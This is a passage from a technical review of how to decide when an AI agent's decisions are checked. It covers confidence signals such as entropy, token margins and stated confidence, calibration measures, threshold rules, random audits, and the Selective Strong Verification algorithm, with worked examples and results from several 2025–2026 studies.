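where $p_{\text{eff}}$ is the distribution over ratings. The system accepts predictions above a threshold. It sends the rest to a verifier model, which checks whether the explanation fits the rating and returns corrections if it does not. If the two models still disagree after three rounds, a human expert decides.

This formula ignores the order of the ratings. A prediction split evenly between 9 and 10 has the same confidence, 0.70, as one split evenly between 1 and 10. In the first case, the lipid is excellent either way, so a check could hardly change what the chemists do. In the second, the lipid may be excellent or useless. A gate that used the variance of the rating, or the loss from acting on the wrong rating, would distinguish the two cases.

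On 800 test molecules, the full system was more accurate than the predictor alone. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.8% on ratings and from 90.3% to 100% on toxicity judgments. With TxGemma-27B, a model specialized for drug development, it rose from 91.3% to 94.2% on ratings and from 94.2% to 100% on toxicity judgments.

These gains are hard to attribute to entropy. The comparison changes the gate, the verifier and the human expert at once, and it includes no system that verifies every prediction or a random selection of them. Li and colleagues report that toxicity accuracy reached 100% only once the expert took part. The confidence score also does not directly measure uncertainty about toxicity, where the smaller model improved most.

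### Deciding when a model should reason

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did compare their gates with random checking. Their check is *chain-of-thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The model first answers directly and computes a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, it answers again using chain-of-thought. They tested three models on seven question sets covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and logic.

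They did not test entropy, but two of their four signals are close relatives of it. One is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. The other is *perplexity*, which they compute from the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ of the direct answer:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right).$$

Entropy averages $-\ln p$ over all the tokens the model could have written, whereas perplexity uses only the tokens it wrote. The third signal, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The fourth is a confidence figure the model states in words.

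To set each threshold, they used 10% of the questions to find the setting that used the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of reasoning every time. The table shows the signal that avoided the most reasoning for each model. We can calculate a random gate's accuracy from the accuracy with no reasoning and the accuracy with reasoning every time.

| Model | Signal | Questions answered with reasoning | Accuracy | Random gate, same share | Always reasoning |
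|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Token probability gap | 68.1% | 79.1% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | P(True) | 73.8% | 82.8% | 79.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 90.8% | 78.4% | 77.1% | 79.1% |

Confidence clearly helped in the first two models. In the smallest, the advantage was only about one point, and no signal consistently beat the random gate across the full range of thresholds. The best signal for one model could fail in another. On GPT-OSS-20B, P(True) often did worse than random. On Qwen3-32B, the token probability gap and perplexity values fell within such a narrow range that the chosen threshold sent every question to reasoning. Ma and colleagues found similar clustering after reinforcement learning, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test whether training caused it here.

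The savings also depended on the type of question. On some general knowledge and common sense datasets, the two larger models could match the accuracy of reasoning on every question while using 30% to 50% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, direct answers were wrong so often that the model could skip little of its reasoning.

An ideal gate, which reasons only when the direct answer is wrong, would have reached 85.0% accuracy on GPT-OSS-20B while reasoning on 45.9% of questions. That is 5.1 points better than always reasoning, because reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. We calculate from these figures that reasoning corrected about 67% of wrong answers and spoiled about 9% of right ones. Even with the best signal for each model, the real gates used reasoning when it wasn't needed on 26.5% of questions for GPT-OSS-20B and 50.8% for Qwen3-8B.

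With the gate based on the token probability gap, GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 65 tokens per question, 13% of the 483 it saved by never reasoning. The gate mostly skips questions that are easy for the model, and those tend to need the shortest reasoning.

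## Measuring whether the signal predicts errors

The token probability gap was a useful gate signal for one of the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested and a useless one for another. A designer therefore has to test a signal on the agent that will use it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as an error.
2. Run the check on a random sample of decisions, whatever the agent's confidence.
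3. Group those decisions by the value of the signal.
4. Compare the error rate in each group with the agent's confidence.

### Deciding what counts as an error

An error can be a wrong answer, a failed episode (one complete attempt at a task) or a suboptimal action. A wrong answer is the easiest to identify, because the designer can compare it with a known correct answer. A failed episode is also easy to observe, but it doesn't show which decision caused the failure.

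*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that one failed step can ruin a task, however confident the agent was at the other steps. If a task needs 20 correct steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the task succeeds only 67% of the time. A confidence of 0.98 at every step is then perfectly calibrated for the individual steps but far too high as an estimate of the chance that the task succeeds.

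An agent can also be unsure of an action that has no effect on success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves while holding nothing. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random during such movements, a policy that copies them will be very uncertain about the gripper, though either choice is fine. A designer should therefore count an action as an error only if it is worse than the best alternative by more than a chosen amount.

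The break-even rule requires that loss, but it is hard to measure because a log records only what followed the action the agent took. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, compared tools that language-model agents had used in the same context. At 49% of the points where the agent had a choice, the model's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative. Part of that figure may be noise, since two equally good tools will often have different success rates over a few runs.

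In a simulator, the designer can restore the same state many times, force a different action each time and see how the episodes end. If both actions succeed about half the time, 100 continuations of each give a standard error of 7 percentage points for the difference. If the true difference were 5 points, the estimate would have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 continuations of each, this would almost never happen.

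Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, ran 2,000 continuations per action to test agents that play small video games, after two mistakes had spoiled earlier attempts. Copying the game had also copied its random number generator, so every continuation was identical and the game seemed to involve no chance. In the next attempt, a fixed cutoff was too low for the amount of sampling noise, so noise alone made two-thirds of the agents' claims about risk appear confirmed.

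### Why the sample has to be random

A gate in use produces data only about the decisions it checks. Suppose it tests the 200 least confident of 1,000 patches and finds that 60 are wrong. If 2% of the other 800 are wrong, the overall error rate is 7.6%. If 20% are wrong, the overall rate is 22%. The gate's log is the same in both cases, even though the second requires a different threshold.

The log can be misleading even about signal values it covers. Suppose the gate also uses a quick review by a small model, and tests a patch with a wide margin only if the review finds something suspicious. Of 500 such patches, the review flags 50, and 20 of those are wrong. Another 5 are wrong among the 450 it passes. The true error rate for wide margins is 5%, but the rate calculated from the log is 40%.

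The remedy is to test some patches at random, including those the gate would let through. Suppose the gate tests all 200 of the least confident patches and finds 60 wrong, then tests a random tenth of the other 800 and finds 4 wrong. Each randomly tested patch represents ten, so the estimate is 60 + 40 = 100 wrong patches out of 1,000, or 10%. Pooling the tests without weights would give 64 out of 280, or 23%.

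Errors are rare at high confidence, so the designer needs many checks there. If 2% of the most confident decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain no errors 36% of the time. To deal with uneven coverage, Prasad ranked 2,000 states by the signal, divided the ranking into seven bands, and tested seven states from each. The top band contained 0.5% of the states. A sample like this shows how the error rate changes with the signal, but the designer has to weight the bands by size to get an overall rate.

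The test on the sample should also be stricter than the agent's ordinary check. Most of the failing patches that Lin and colleagues examined had passed the agents' own tests, so an audit using only those tests would have counted them as correct.

### Four measures of a confidence signal

Suppose a designer has tested 100 randomly chosen patches, and the agent gave each one of three levels of confidence:

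| Confidence | Patches | Right | Wrong | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and observed success, weighted by the number of decisions in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success}_k - \text{confidence}_k\bigr|.$$

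For the patches, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.075. The result depends on how the designer groups the patches, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same group cancel. If half the patches have a confidence of 0.9, the other half have 0.5, and 70% of each half are right, the ECE is 0.2 when each half is its own group and zero when all the patches are in one group.

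**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A correct patch with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The average for the 100 patches is 0.162. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split the score into a part for poor calibration, here 0.006, and a part for the uncertainty that remains within each group, here 0.156. Recalibrating this signal could therefore improve its score only slightly.

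The **area under the ROC curve (AUC)** for a confidence signal is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 74 right patches and 26 wrong ones form 1,924 pairs. The right patch has higher confidence in 1,197 pairs and ties in 510, so the AUC is (1,197 + 510/2)/1,924, or 0.75.

**The risk–coverage curve** plots the error rate among the decisions the agent leaves unchecked (risk) against the share it leaves unchecked (coverage), starting with its most confident decisions. For the patches, the risk is 10% at 50% coverage, 17.5% at 80% and 26% at 100%. This is the easiest of the four measures to relate to a gate. If the agent tests the 20 patches it is least confident in, it catches 12 of the 26 wrong ones, whereas testing 20 at random would catch about 5.

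A policy that is right 90% of the time and gives every decision a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But a gate can't use that confidence to choose which decisions to check, because it is the same for all of them. Its AUC is 0.5, and the policy's risk is 10% at every level of coverage.

This policy's Brier score of 0.09 is better than the 0.162 for the patches only because the policy makes fewer errors. A constant confidence equal to the success rate $p$ always has a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, so that is the baseline for comparison. For the patches, the baseline is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, and the agent's signal improves on it by 0.03.

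When a sample mixes easy and hard tasks, AUC can be high even if the signal can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at one task and 10% at another, and its confidence depends only on which task it faces. With equal numbers of attempts, the AUC is 0.90. Hathidara (2026) found in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that language-model agents trained to predict success could recognize from the first step which tasks they would fail, but had more difficulty telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. A signal that only distinguishes between tasks helps a gate decide which tasks to check, but not which steps within them.

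### Turning a margin or an entropy into an error rate

AUC and the risk–coverage curve use only the ranking of decisions, so a designer can compute them from raw margins or entropies. ECE, the Brier score and the break-even rule need probabilities, which the designer can get by fitting a curve to the random sample.

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic curve to a signal $x$:

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha x + \beta)}}.$$

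The fitting procedure picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed outcomes most probable. If it gives $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for the Q-value margin, a margin of 20 means a 0.90 chance of being right, and a margin of 5 means a 0.67 chance. The designer can also use the formula to find the margin for a given probability. With these values, the break-even probability of 0.95 for a perfect test suite corresponds to a margin of 27.4, and the 0.915 for the imperfect suite corresponds to 21.7. For entropy, $\alpha$ would normally be negative.

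*Isotonic fitting* assumes only that the error rate never falls as the signal indicates less confidence. Suppose four equally large groups, ordered from lowest entropy to highest, have error rates of 4%, 10%, 8% and 25%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 9%. It can fit any curve that never falls, but it needs more data than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers.

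Neither method can improve a poor ranking. A logistic curve with the expected slope keeps the decisions in the same order, so the AUC does not change. If the signal is unrelated to errors, a good fit gives every decision the average error rate. To improve the ranking, the designer has to add information, for instance by fitting the curve to both the margin and an ensemble's disagreement about it.

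The fit between signal and error rate applies only to the version of the agent it was made on. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) tracked a search agent through 900 steps of training. The average margin between the sampled token and its closest competitors rose by about 50% to 70% on search segments, and entropy fell even faster. A curve fitted early in training would give the wrong error rates later, and the two signals would need separate corrections. A fit can also go out of date after deployment, when the tasks change.

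### Measured results for entropy and margins

Three studies tested entropy directly against success, and it was at best a moderately good signal.

*ExpSeek* (2026) measured the entropy of individual steps by agents that search the web. Correct steps had lower entropy on average, but entropy was worse at separating correct from incorrect steps when the agent was gathering information (AUC 0.62) than when it was giving an answer (AUC 0.72). An exploring agent has several reasonable things to try next, so its entropy is often high even when it is doing well.

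*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on three sets of difficult research questions, which took an average of 14 to 32 steps. The best entropy signal was the highest entropy of any single token in the attempt. Calculated after the agent had finished, this signal had an average AUC of 0.70 across the 15 combinations of model and question set, with a range of 0.61 to 0.76. A confidence figure that the agent stated in words at the last step did much better, averaging 0.85.

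Halfway through the task, however, no signal had an average AUC above 0.60, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Li and colleagues trace this to changes of direction. In one example, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador stated a confidence of 70% at first and 55% three steps later. It then combined its clues in a new search, found the right man and finished at 95%. The early figures described searches it had since abandoned. Confidence correlated only weakly with success up to the last change of direction (less than 0.15), but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps afterwards. For tasks like these, the evidence supports checking the finished answer much more strongly than interrupting the agent midway.

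Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested entropy in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Average entropy had an AUC between 0.41 and 0.57 in every setting, no better than chance in most of them.

There is less direct evidence about Q-value margins. In Crockett and colleagues' robot experiment, the margin flagged 67.3% of wrong actions. They measured how well the margin ranked decisions but did not convert it into an error rate. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the difference in success rate between two tools in the same context. Training explicitly on this difference reduced the average prediction error from 0.48 to 0.21 on one benchmark and from 0.38 to 0.18 on another. This tests a learned value gap directly, but some of the "true" gaps came from a simulator or a language model's judgment.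 An average error of 0.18 is also large when the two tools' success rates differ by only a few percentage points.

### Action probabilities and the link to value

Several other studies measured the probability of the chosen action, which is related to entropy but ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, describes an extreme failure. The agent is a controller that sets up a language model for each task by choosing among 729 combinations of settings, such as the prompt, the retrieved material and the number of verification passes. Paul trained two kinds of controller for a total of 240 episodes. One estimates the value of each combination, and the other learns their probabilities directly.

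The average confidence was 0.0014 for both, while their success rates were 0.64 and 0.58, and the ECE was 0.607. Confidence was this low because 729 options looked about equally good, so each got a probability of about 1/729, or 0.0014. Many of the combinations can solve the task, so a low probability for one of them is little indication of whether it will fail. A gate that triggered a request for help below a confidence of 0.5 would have done so every time. Paul suggests rescaling the probabilities or using the margin between the two highest values instead, but tested neither.

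*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) reports numbers that look more reasonable. The paper tests four robot models, some in compressed versions, on simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 500 trials in each of 22 settings. Confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the robot's first action. The ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381 and was below 0.10 in ten of the 22 settings.

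Despite those low Brier scores, the model did worse in all 22 settings than a constant confidence equal to the success rate $p$, which would have scored $p(1-p)$. For instance, OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of trials with one set of objects. Its Brier score was 0.108, and a constant confidence of 0.88 would have scored 0.106. The constant has an advantage, because it uses the success rate from the same trials. The raw probabilities might also rank the trials usefully once a designer has rescaled them.

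Zollo and Zemel reduced ECE by up to about 40% by averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, but the Brier score was then better than the constant's in only three of the 12 settings they tested, by 0.001 or less. They also fitted a separate logistic curve to each dimension of movement, since the ECE of one dimension could be twice that of another. This consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve for the average, by almost 20% in some cases.

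The timing of the measurement also mattered. In six OpenVLA settings, calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed attempt, the policy may assign high probability to the next movement even though the robot has already knocked the bottle over. The research agents' signals, however, became useful only at the end, so a designer can't assume that the same point in a task is best for every agent.

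Francis-Meretzki and colleagues got much more out of action probabilities by fitting them to the outcomes of whole episodes. Their method rests on a connection between calibration and Q-values. Let $p$ be the chance that an episode will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, and let $f$ be the agent's stated confidence. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

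which is lowest when $f = p$. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for success, nothing otherwise, and no discounting, then $p$ is also its expected future reward. That is the definition of the Q-value of the action it is about to take. A designer who wants a calibrated prediction of success can therefore use the methods that reinforcement learning already has for estimating values. The confidence is then the value of the chosen action, not its margin over the next best.

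The usual way to learn values is *temporal-difference* learning. Instead of moving every prediction toward the final result, it moves each one toward the prediction at the next step, and only the last toward the result $y$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2 + \bigl(f(h_T) - y\bigr)^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. The later prediction stays fixed during each update. Suppose a robot grips a cup well and then drops it through bad luck. Ordinary training would treat the good grip as a step toward failure, whereas this method gives it credit for leading to a state that usually ends in success.

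The table compares raw entropy with two small networks that take the action probabilities over time as input. One network was trained only on final results, and the other by temporal differences. All figures are for tasks not used to train the networks.

| Robot model and tasks | AUC, entropy | AUC, final results | AUC, temporal difference | Brier, final results | Brier, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
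| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

In four of the five settings, the probabilities contained useful information that average entropy had lost. The exception was the Franka recordings, where half of the attempts succeeded. Always predicting 0.5 for them would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the best network barely improved on that.

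### Stated confidence and the spread of returns

Stated confidence can score very differently on calibration and discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to answer mathematics problems and give the probability that each answer was right. Fewer than 5% of the stated probabilities were below 0.5, and the models were often just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

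They then trained one model on better-calibrated confidence figures for mathematical tasks and tested it on general questions. Its ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. A gate with a fixed number of checks would have done worse after this training, even though the model's confidence was closer to its real success rate. Further training with a calibration reward raised the AUC to 0.71 and reduced the ECE to 0.18.

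The last group of studies tested uncertainty about returns. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis at the University of Alberta, compared three signals that a student agent can use to decide when to ask a teacher for advice. The signals were disagreement in an ensemble, variation under dropout, and the output of a *variance network*, which learns to predict the spread as well as the average. Nuttall checked each by playing 100 episodes from the starting state of four simple control tasks and counting how often the actual return fell within the predicted range, which should be 90% of the time for a 90% range.

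None of the three methods was well calibrated, and most of the ranges were too narrow. The test is partly unfair to ensembles and dropout, because they measure uncertainty about the *average* return, while the returns from the 100 episodes also vary by chance. An ensemble whose members all predicted the average exactly would have a range of zero width and would fail. In Lunar Lander, the variance network had a calibration error of 5.66, compared with 1.11 for the ensemble. Yet students that used the variance network learned about as well as those that used the ensemble when the threshold for asking was fixed, and much better when it was adaptive. Nuttall concludes that calibration may matter less for requesting advice, which makes sense if the student only needs to identify the most uncertain states.

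Some agents predict the whole distribution of returns for each action, and a cautious user might use these predictions to find states where one of the top two actions is safer than the other. Prasad tested whether the predicted differences in risk are real. The test removes the difference between the two actions' average returns, so it does not evaluate the Q-value margin. In 33 training runs, between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted differences in risk were false, depending on the method and game. The correlation between predicted and actual differences was about zero.

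Prasad ran the same test on a simple corridor game with built-in gambles of known size. The test confirmed 96% to 100% of the real differences there, so a faulty test does not explain the poor results in the other games. Recalibration did not fix the predictions in those games, because the spread of the predictions contained no usable information about the true risk.

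## Setting the threshold and keeping it right in use

A designer who knows how a signal relates to errors still has to choose the threshold at which the gate runs a check. The designer can calculate it by weighing the resources a check uses against the harm an error causes, from a limit on the number of checks, or from a limit on the error rate. These methods can give very different thresholds on the same data.

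Suppose a designer tests a random sample of 1,000 patches with a perfect test suite and groups them by calibrated confidence:

| Confidence | Patches | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.96 | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.40 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

As before, a test costs 5 and a wrong merge costs 100. The budget is 100 tests, and the error limit allows at most 5% of the untested patches to be wrong.

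| Method | Patches the gate tests | Tests | Wrong patches merged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Confidence 0.90 and below | 400 | 12 | 3,200 |
| Budget | Confidence 0.40 | 100 | 57 | 6,200 |
| Error limit | Confidence 0.75 and below | 200 | 32 | 4,200 |

The cost rule and the error limit both use 5%, but the cost rule applies it to each group and the error limit applies it to an average. Patches at 0.90 confidence are wrong 10% of the time, so the agent tests them under the cost rule. Under the error limit, it accepts them without testing because the more confident groups bring the average down to 4%.

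### What each method needs

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, the price of a check, the loss from an error and the accuracy of the check. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that exactly one threshold minimizes the expected cost when confidence is calibrated and the human who takes over is always right. That threshold is the break-even point for a perfect check, which is 0.95 for the patches. If the agent overstates every probability by 0.03, it acts whenever its true chance of being right is above 0.92, and the expected cost rises.

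They also measured the thresholds that language models use when they decide for themselves whether to act or ask a human. Eight models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case. The accuracy at which a model asked for help half the time ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 90% for four of the others. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as asking, the best threshold is 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking 62.0% of the time without being told this ratio, 63.9% when told it, and 78.8% with both the ratio and extended reasoning. Computing the threshold outside the model is safer than stating the ratio in a prompt and relying on the model to apply it.

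The threshold is lower if the helper can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a small model that can hand its task to a larger one. Let $b$ be the chance that the small model will finish correctly, $q$ the chance that the larger one is right, $\gamma$ the price of handing over and $L$ the loss from an error. The small model has $T-t$ steps left, which cost $\kappa$ each. Handing over costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$ on average and carrying on costs $(T-t)\kappa + (1-b)L$, so handing over is cheaper when

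$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

If the larger model is right 90% of the time, the price is 5 and the loss is 100, the threshold is 0.85 at the last step. With four steps left, each costing 0.5, it rises to 0.87. The formula compares handing over now with never handing over, so it leaves out the option of working for another step and then deciding.

The prices used to set a threshold don't have to be exact. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) tests rules for when a system that monitors a data stream should call a language model. With the loss from a missed event fixed at 100, the best threshold for a simple trigger was stable across a hundredfold range of call prices. CUSUM, a detector that adds up small deviations, was more sensitive to price. Its best threshold rose from 4.79 to 10.0 when the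 price went from 5 to 10. When random variation typically changed the price by a factor of about 2.7, results were 15% to 20% worse.

If the budget covers checks on a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, the signal only has to rank decisions by confidence. The designer takes recent decisions, finds the signal value that separates the least confident 10% from the rest, and uses this *quantile* as the threshold. This works with a raw margin or entropy and needs no record of which decisions were right. But the number of checks then doesn't depend on how many errors the agent makes. In the example, the gate leaves patches at 0.75 untested, although testing each one would cost 5 and save 25.

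A threshold set on old data also stops matching the budget when the signal changes, as it did when training made Ma and colleagues' language model more confident. Recalculating the quantile restores the number of checks, but the gate would still check only 10% of decisions even if the agent started making the wrong decision half the time. If many decisions have the same signal value, the gate must select among them at random to stay within the budget.

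Telling a language-model agent its budget does not have the same effect as setting a threshold. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 questions that required an expensive research tool. Raising the budget from less than was needed to twice what was needed increased the model's use of the tool only from 0% to 2.6%. On questions that cheap evidence could answer, Gemini used the tool 1.4% of the time with a small budget and 19.4% with a large one.

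To set a threshold that meets an error limit, a designer needs enough decisions with known outcomes. In the sample, 4% of the 800 untested patches are wrong, but the true rate could be higher. The Wilson bound, a standard upper estimate, is about 5.3% at 95% confidence. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% therefore has to test the patches at 0.90 as well, which lowers the bound to about 3.2%.

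The designer also has to decide what the limit is a percentage of. The 32 wrong merges are 4% of the untested patches, 3.2% of all patches and 27% of the wrong patches. Researchers use all of these rates, so a 5% target in one system can be much stricter than a 5% target in another.

### The feedback problem

Whichever method the designer uses, the gate leaves patches at 0.99 untested. Suppose a new version of a software library makes the agent wrong on 8% of these patches instead of 1%. That adds 28 wrong merges per thousand patches overall, at a loss of 2,800, and makes testing these patches worthwhile. But because the gate doesn't test them, its records look the same as before. The threshold stays the same unless users report the bugs and someone traces them back to these patches.

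Random checks of confident decisions must therefore continue once the gate is in use. If the gate tests 5% of the patches at 0.99, it runs 20 extra tests per thousand patches, at a cost of 100. These tests have an 81% chance of finding at least one wrong patch at the new error rate, compared with 18% at the old rate. A single wrong patch is therefore weak evidence of a change, and distinguishing the two rates may take several thousand patches.

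### How Selective Strong Verification moves its thresholds

Kiyani and colleagues include random checks in Selective Strong Verification (SSV), their online algorithm for deciding whether to accept, reject or check an answer. Like their rule for calibrated scores, SSV uses two thresholds, but it adjusts them in response to verdicts.

The designer sets two targets. The first, $\alpha$, is the share of wrong answers that the gate may accept unchecked, and $\beta$ is the share of right answers that it may reject unchecked. The designer also chooses a step size $\eta$, starting values for the reject threshold $\tau_R$ and the accept threshold $\tau_A$, and the probabilities $q_A$ and $q_R$ of a random check. For each answer, the algorithm then does the following:

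1. It gets a score $w$ between 0 and 1 from a cheap verifier.
2. If $w$ is above $\tau_A$, it accepts the answer with probability $1-q_A$ and otherwise runs the expensive check. If $w$ is below $\tau_R$, it rejects the answer with probability $1-q_R$ and otherwise checks. Between the thresholds, it always checks.
3. It records $q$, the probability that it would check this answer, which is $q_A$, $q_R$ or 1.
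4. If it ran the check, it follows the verdict and updates the thresholds. If it didn't, it leaves them alone.

When a check finds a wrong answer, the accept threshold changes:

$$\tau_A \leftarrow \max\left\{\tau_R,\; \tau_A + \eta\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[w > \tau_A] - \alpha}{q}\right\}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[w > \tau_A]$ is 1 if the score was above the accept threshold and 0 otherwise. When a check finds a right answer, the reject threshold changes instead:

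$$\tau_R \leftarrow \min\left\{\tau_A,\; \tau_R + \eta\,\frac{\beta - \mathbf{1}[w < \tau_R]}{q}\right\}.$$

The maximum and minimum stop the thresholds from crossing.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.15$, $\eta = 0.01$, $q_A = 0.1$ and the accept threshold is 0.80. If a random check finds a wrong answer with a score of 0.90, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.85/0.1 = 0.085, and the gate becomes more cautious. If the gate checks an answer in the middle region and finds it wrong, the threshold falls by 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. The few large rises balance the many small falls when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold.

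Dividing by $q$ is called *importance weighting*. It makes each wrong answer from a one-in-ten random check count ten times, as in the earlier sample of patches. Without this step, and with no answers in the reject region, the threshold would settle at a level that about 64% of wrong answers exceed. The threshold would still appear to be on target, because only 15% of the wrong answers the gate had checked would exceed it.

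### What the bound covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, after $T$ answers and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of wrong answers accepted unchecked is at most $\alpha + \Delta(N_0)$. The share of right answers rejected unchecked is at most $\beta + \Delta(N_1)$. Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers so far, and

$$\Delta(N) = \frac{1 + 2\eta/q_{\min}}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N q_{\min}}} + \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq_{\min}},$$

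where $q_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of a random check.

The first term comes from the movement of the threshold. Its numerator bounds how far the threshold can end up from its starting point, and a bad starting point takes longer to correct when the step size is small. This term would remain even if the gate checked every answer. The square-root term is usually the largest and comes from randomness in which answers the gate checks. Halving $q_{\min}$ makes it 41% larger. The last term accounts for the large effect a single heavily weighted check can have.

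With $\eta = 0.05$, $q_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the three terms are 0.04, 0.30 and 0.01 after 1,000 wrong answers. For a target of 0.15, the theorem then guarantees only that the gate has accepted at most about 50% of those wrong answers unchecked. The bound falls to about 18% after 100,000 wrong answers, which takes a million answers if a tenth of them are wrong.

The theorem requires no assumptions about the questions, the language model or the quality of the cheap verifier, but it treats the expensive verdict as the definition of a right answer. It doesn't limit the number of checks, so a gate with uninformative scores may have to check most answers to meet its targets. Kiyani and colleagues describe the control as uniform over time, but their theorem fixes $T$ in advance, so it covers only one chosen moment rather than every moment at once.

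The guarantee is also an average over all answers. Suppose 90% of the wrong patches are in a common programming language and the rest are in an obscure one. The gate could accept 10% of the wrong patches in the common language and 60% of those in the obscure one, and still meet a target of 15% overall.

### Results on mathematics and Sudoku

In the mathematics test, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, DeepSeek-Chat gave each solution a cheap score, and GPT-4o did the expensive check by comparing the final answer with the answer key. If the gate rejected a solution, the model could try again up to a fixed number of times. On the hardest problems, SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 expensive checks per problem, while checking every solution reached 63.5% with 2.8. SSV saved a larger share of the checks on easier problems, where the cheap scores separated right and wrong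 answers better (AUC was 0.88 on level 2 and 0.74 on level 5).

With both targets at 5%, the final error rates on MATH were between 4.3% and 5.3%. Kiyani and colleagues varied the step size by difficulty level and target, so a designer may not match the targets this closely on the first attempt.

In the Sudoku test, GPT-4o-mini filled in a 4 × 4 grid one digit at a time, and a program could check each digit against the solution. The last column of the table shows our calculation for a simple alternative that checks every move in randomly chosen puzzles and none in the rest.

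| Both targets | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle | Random alternative, same number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 | – |
| 0.1% | 43.1% | 3.31 | 40.2% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 39.3% |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 37.7% |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 36.1% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 | 35.0% |
| Cheap scores only | 33.6% | 0 | – |

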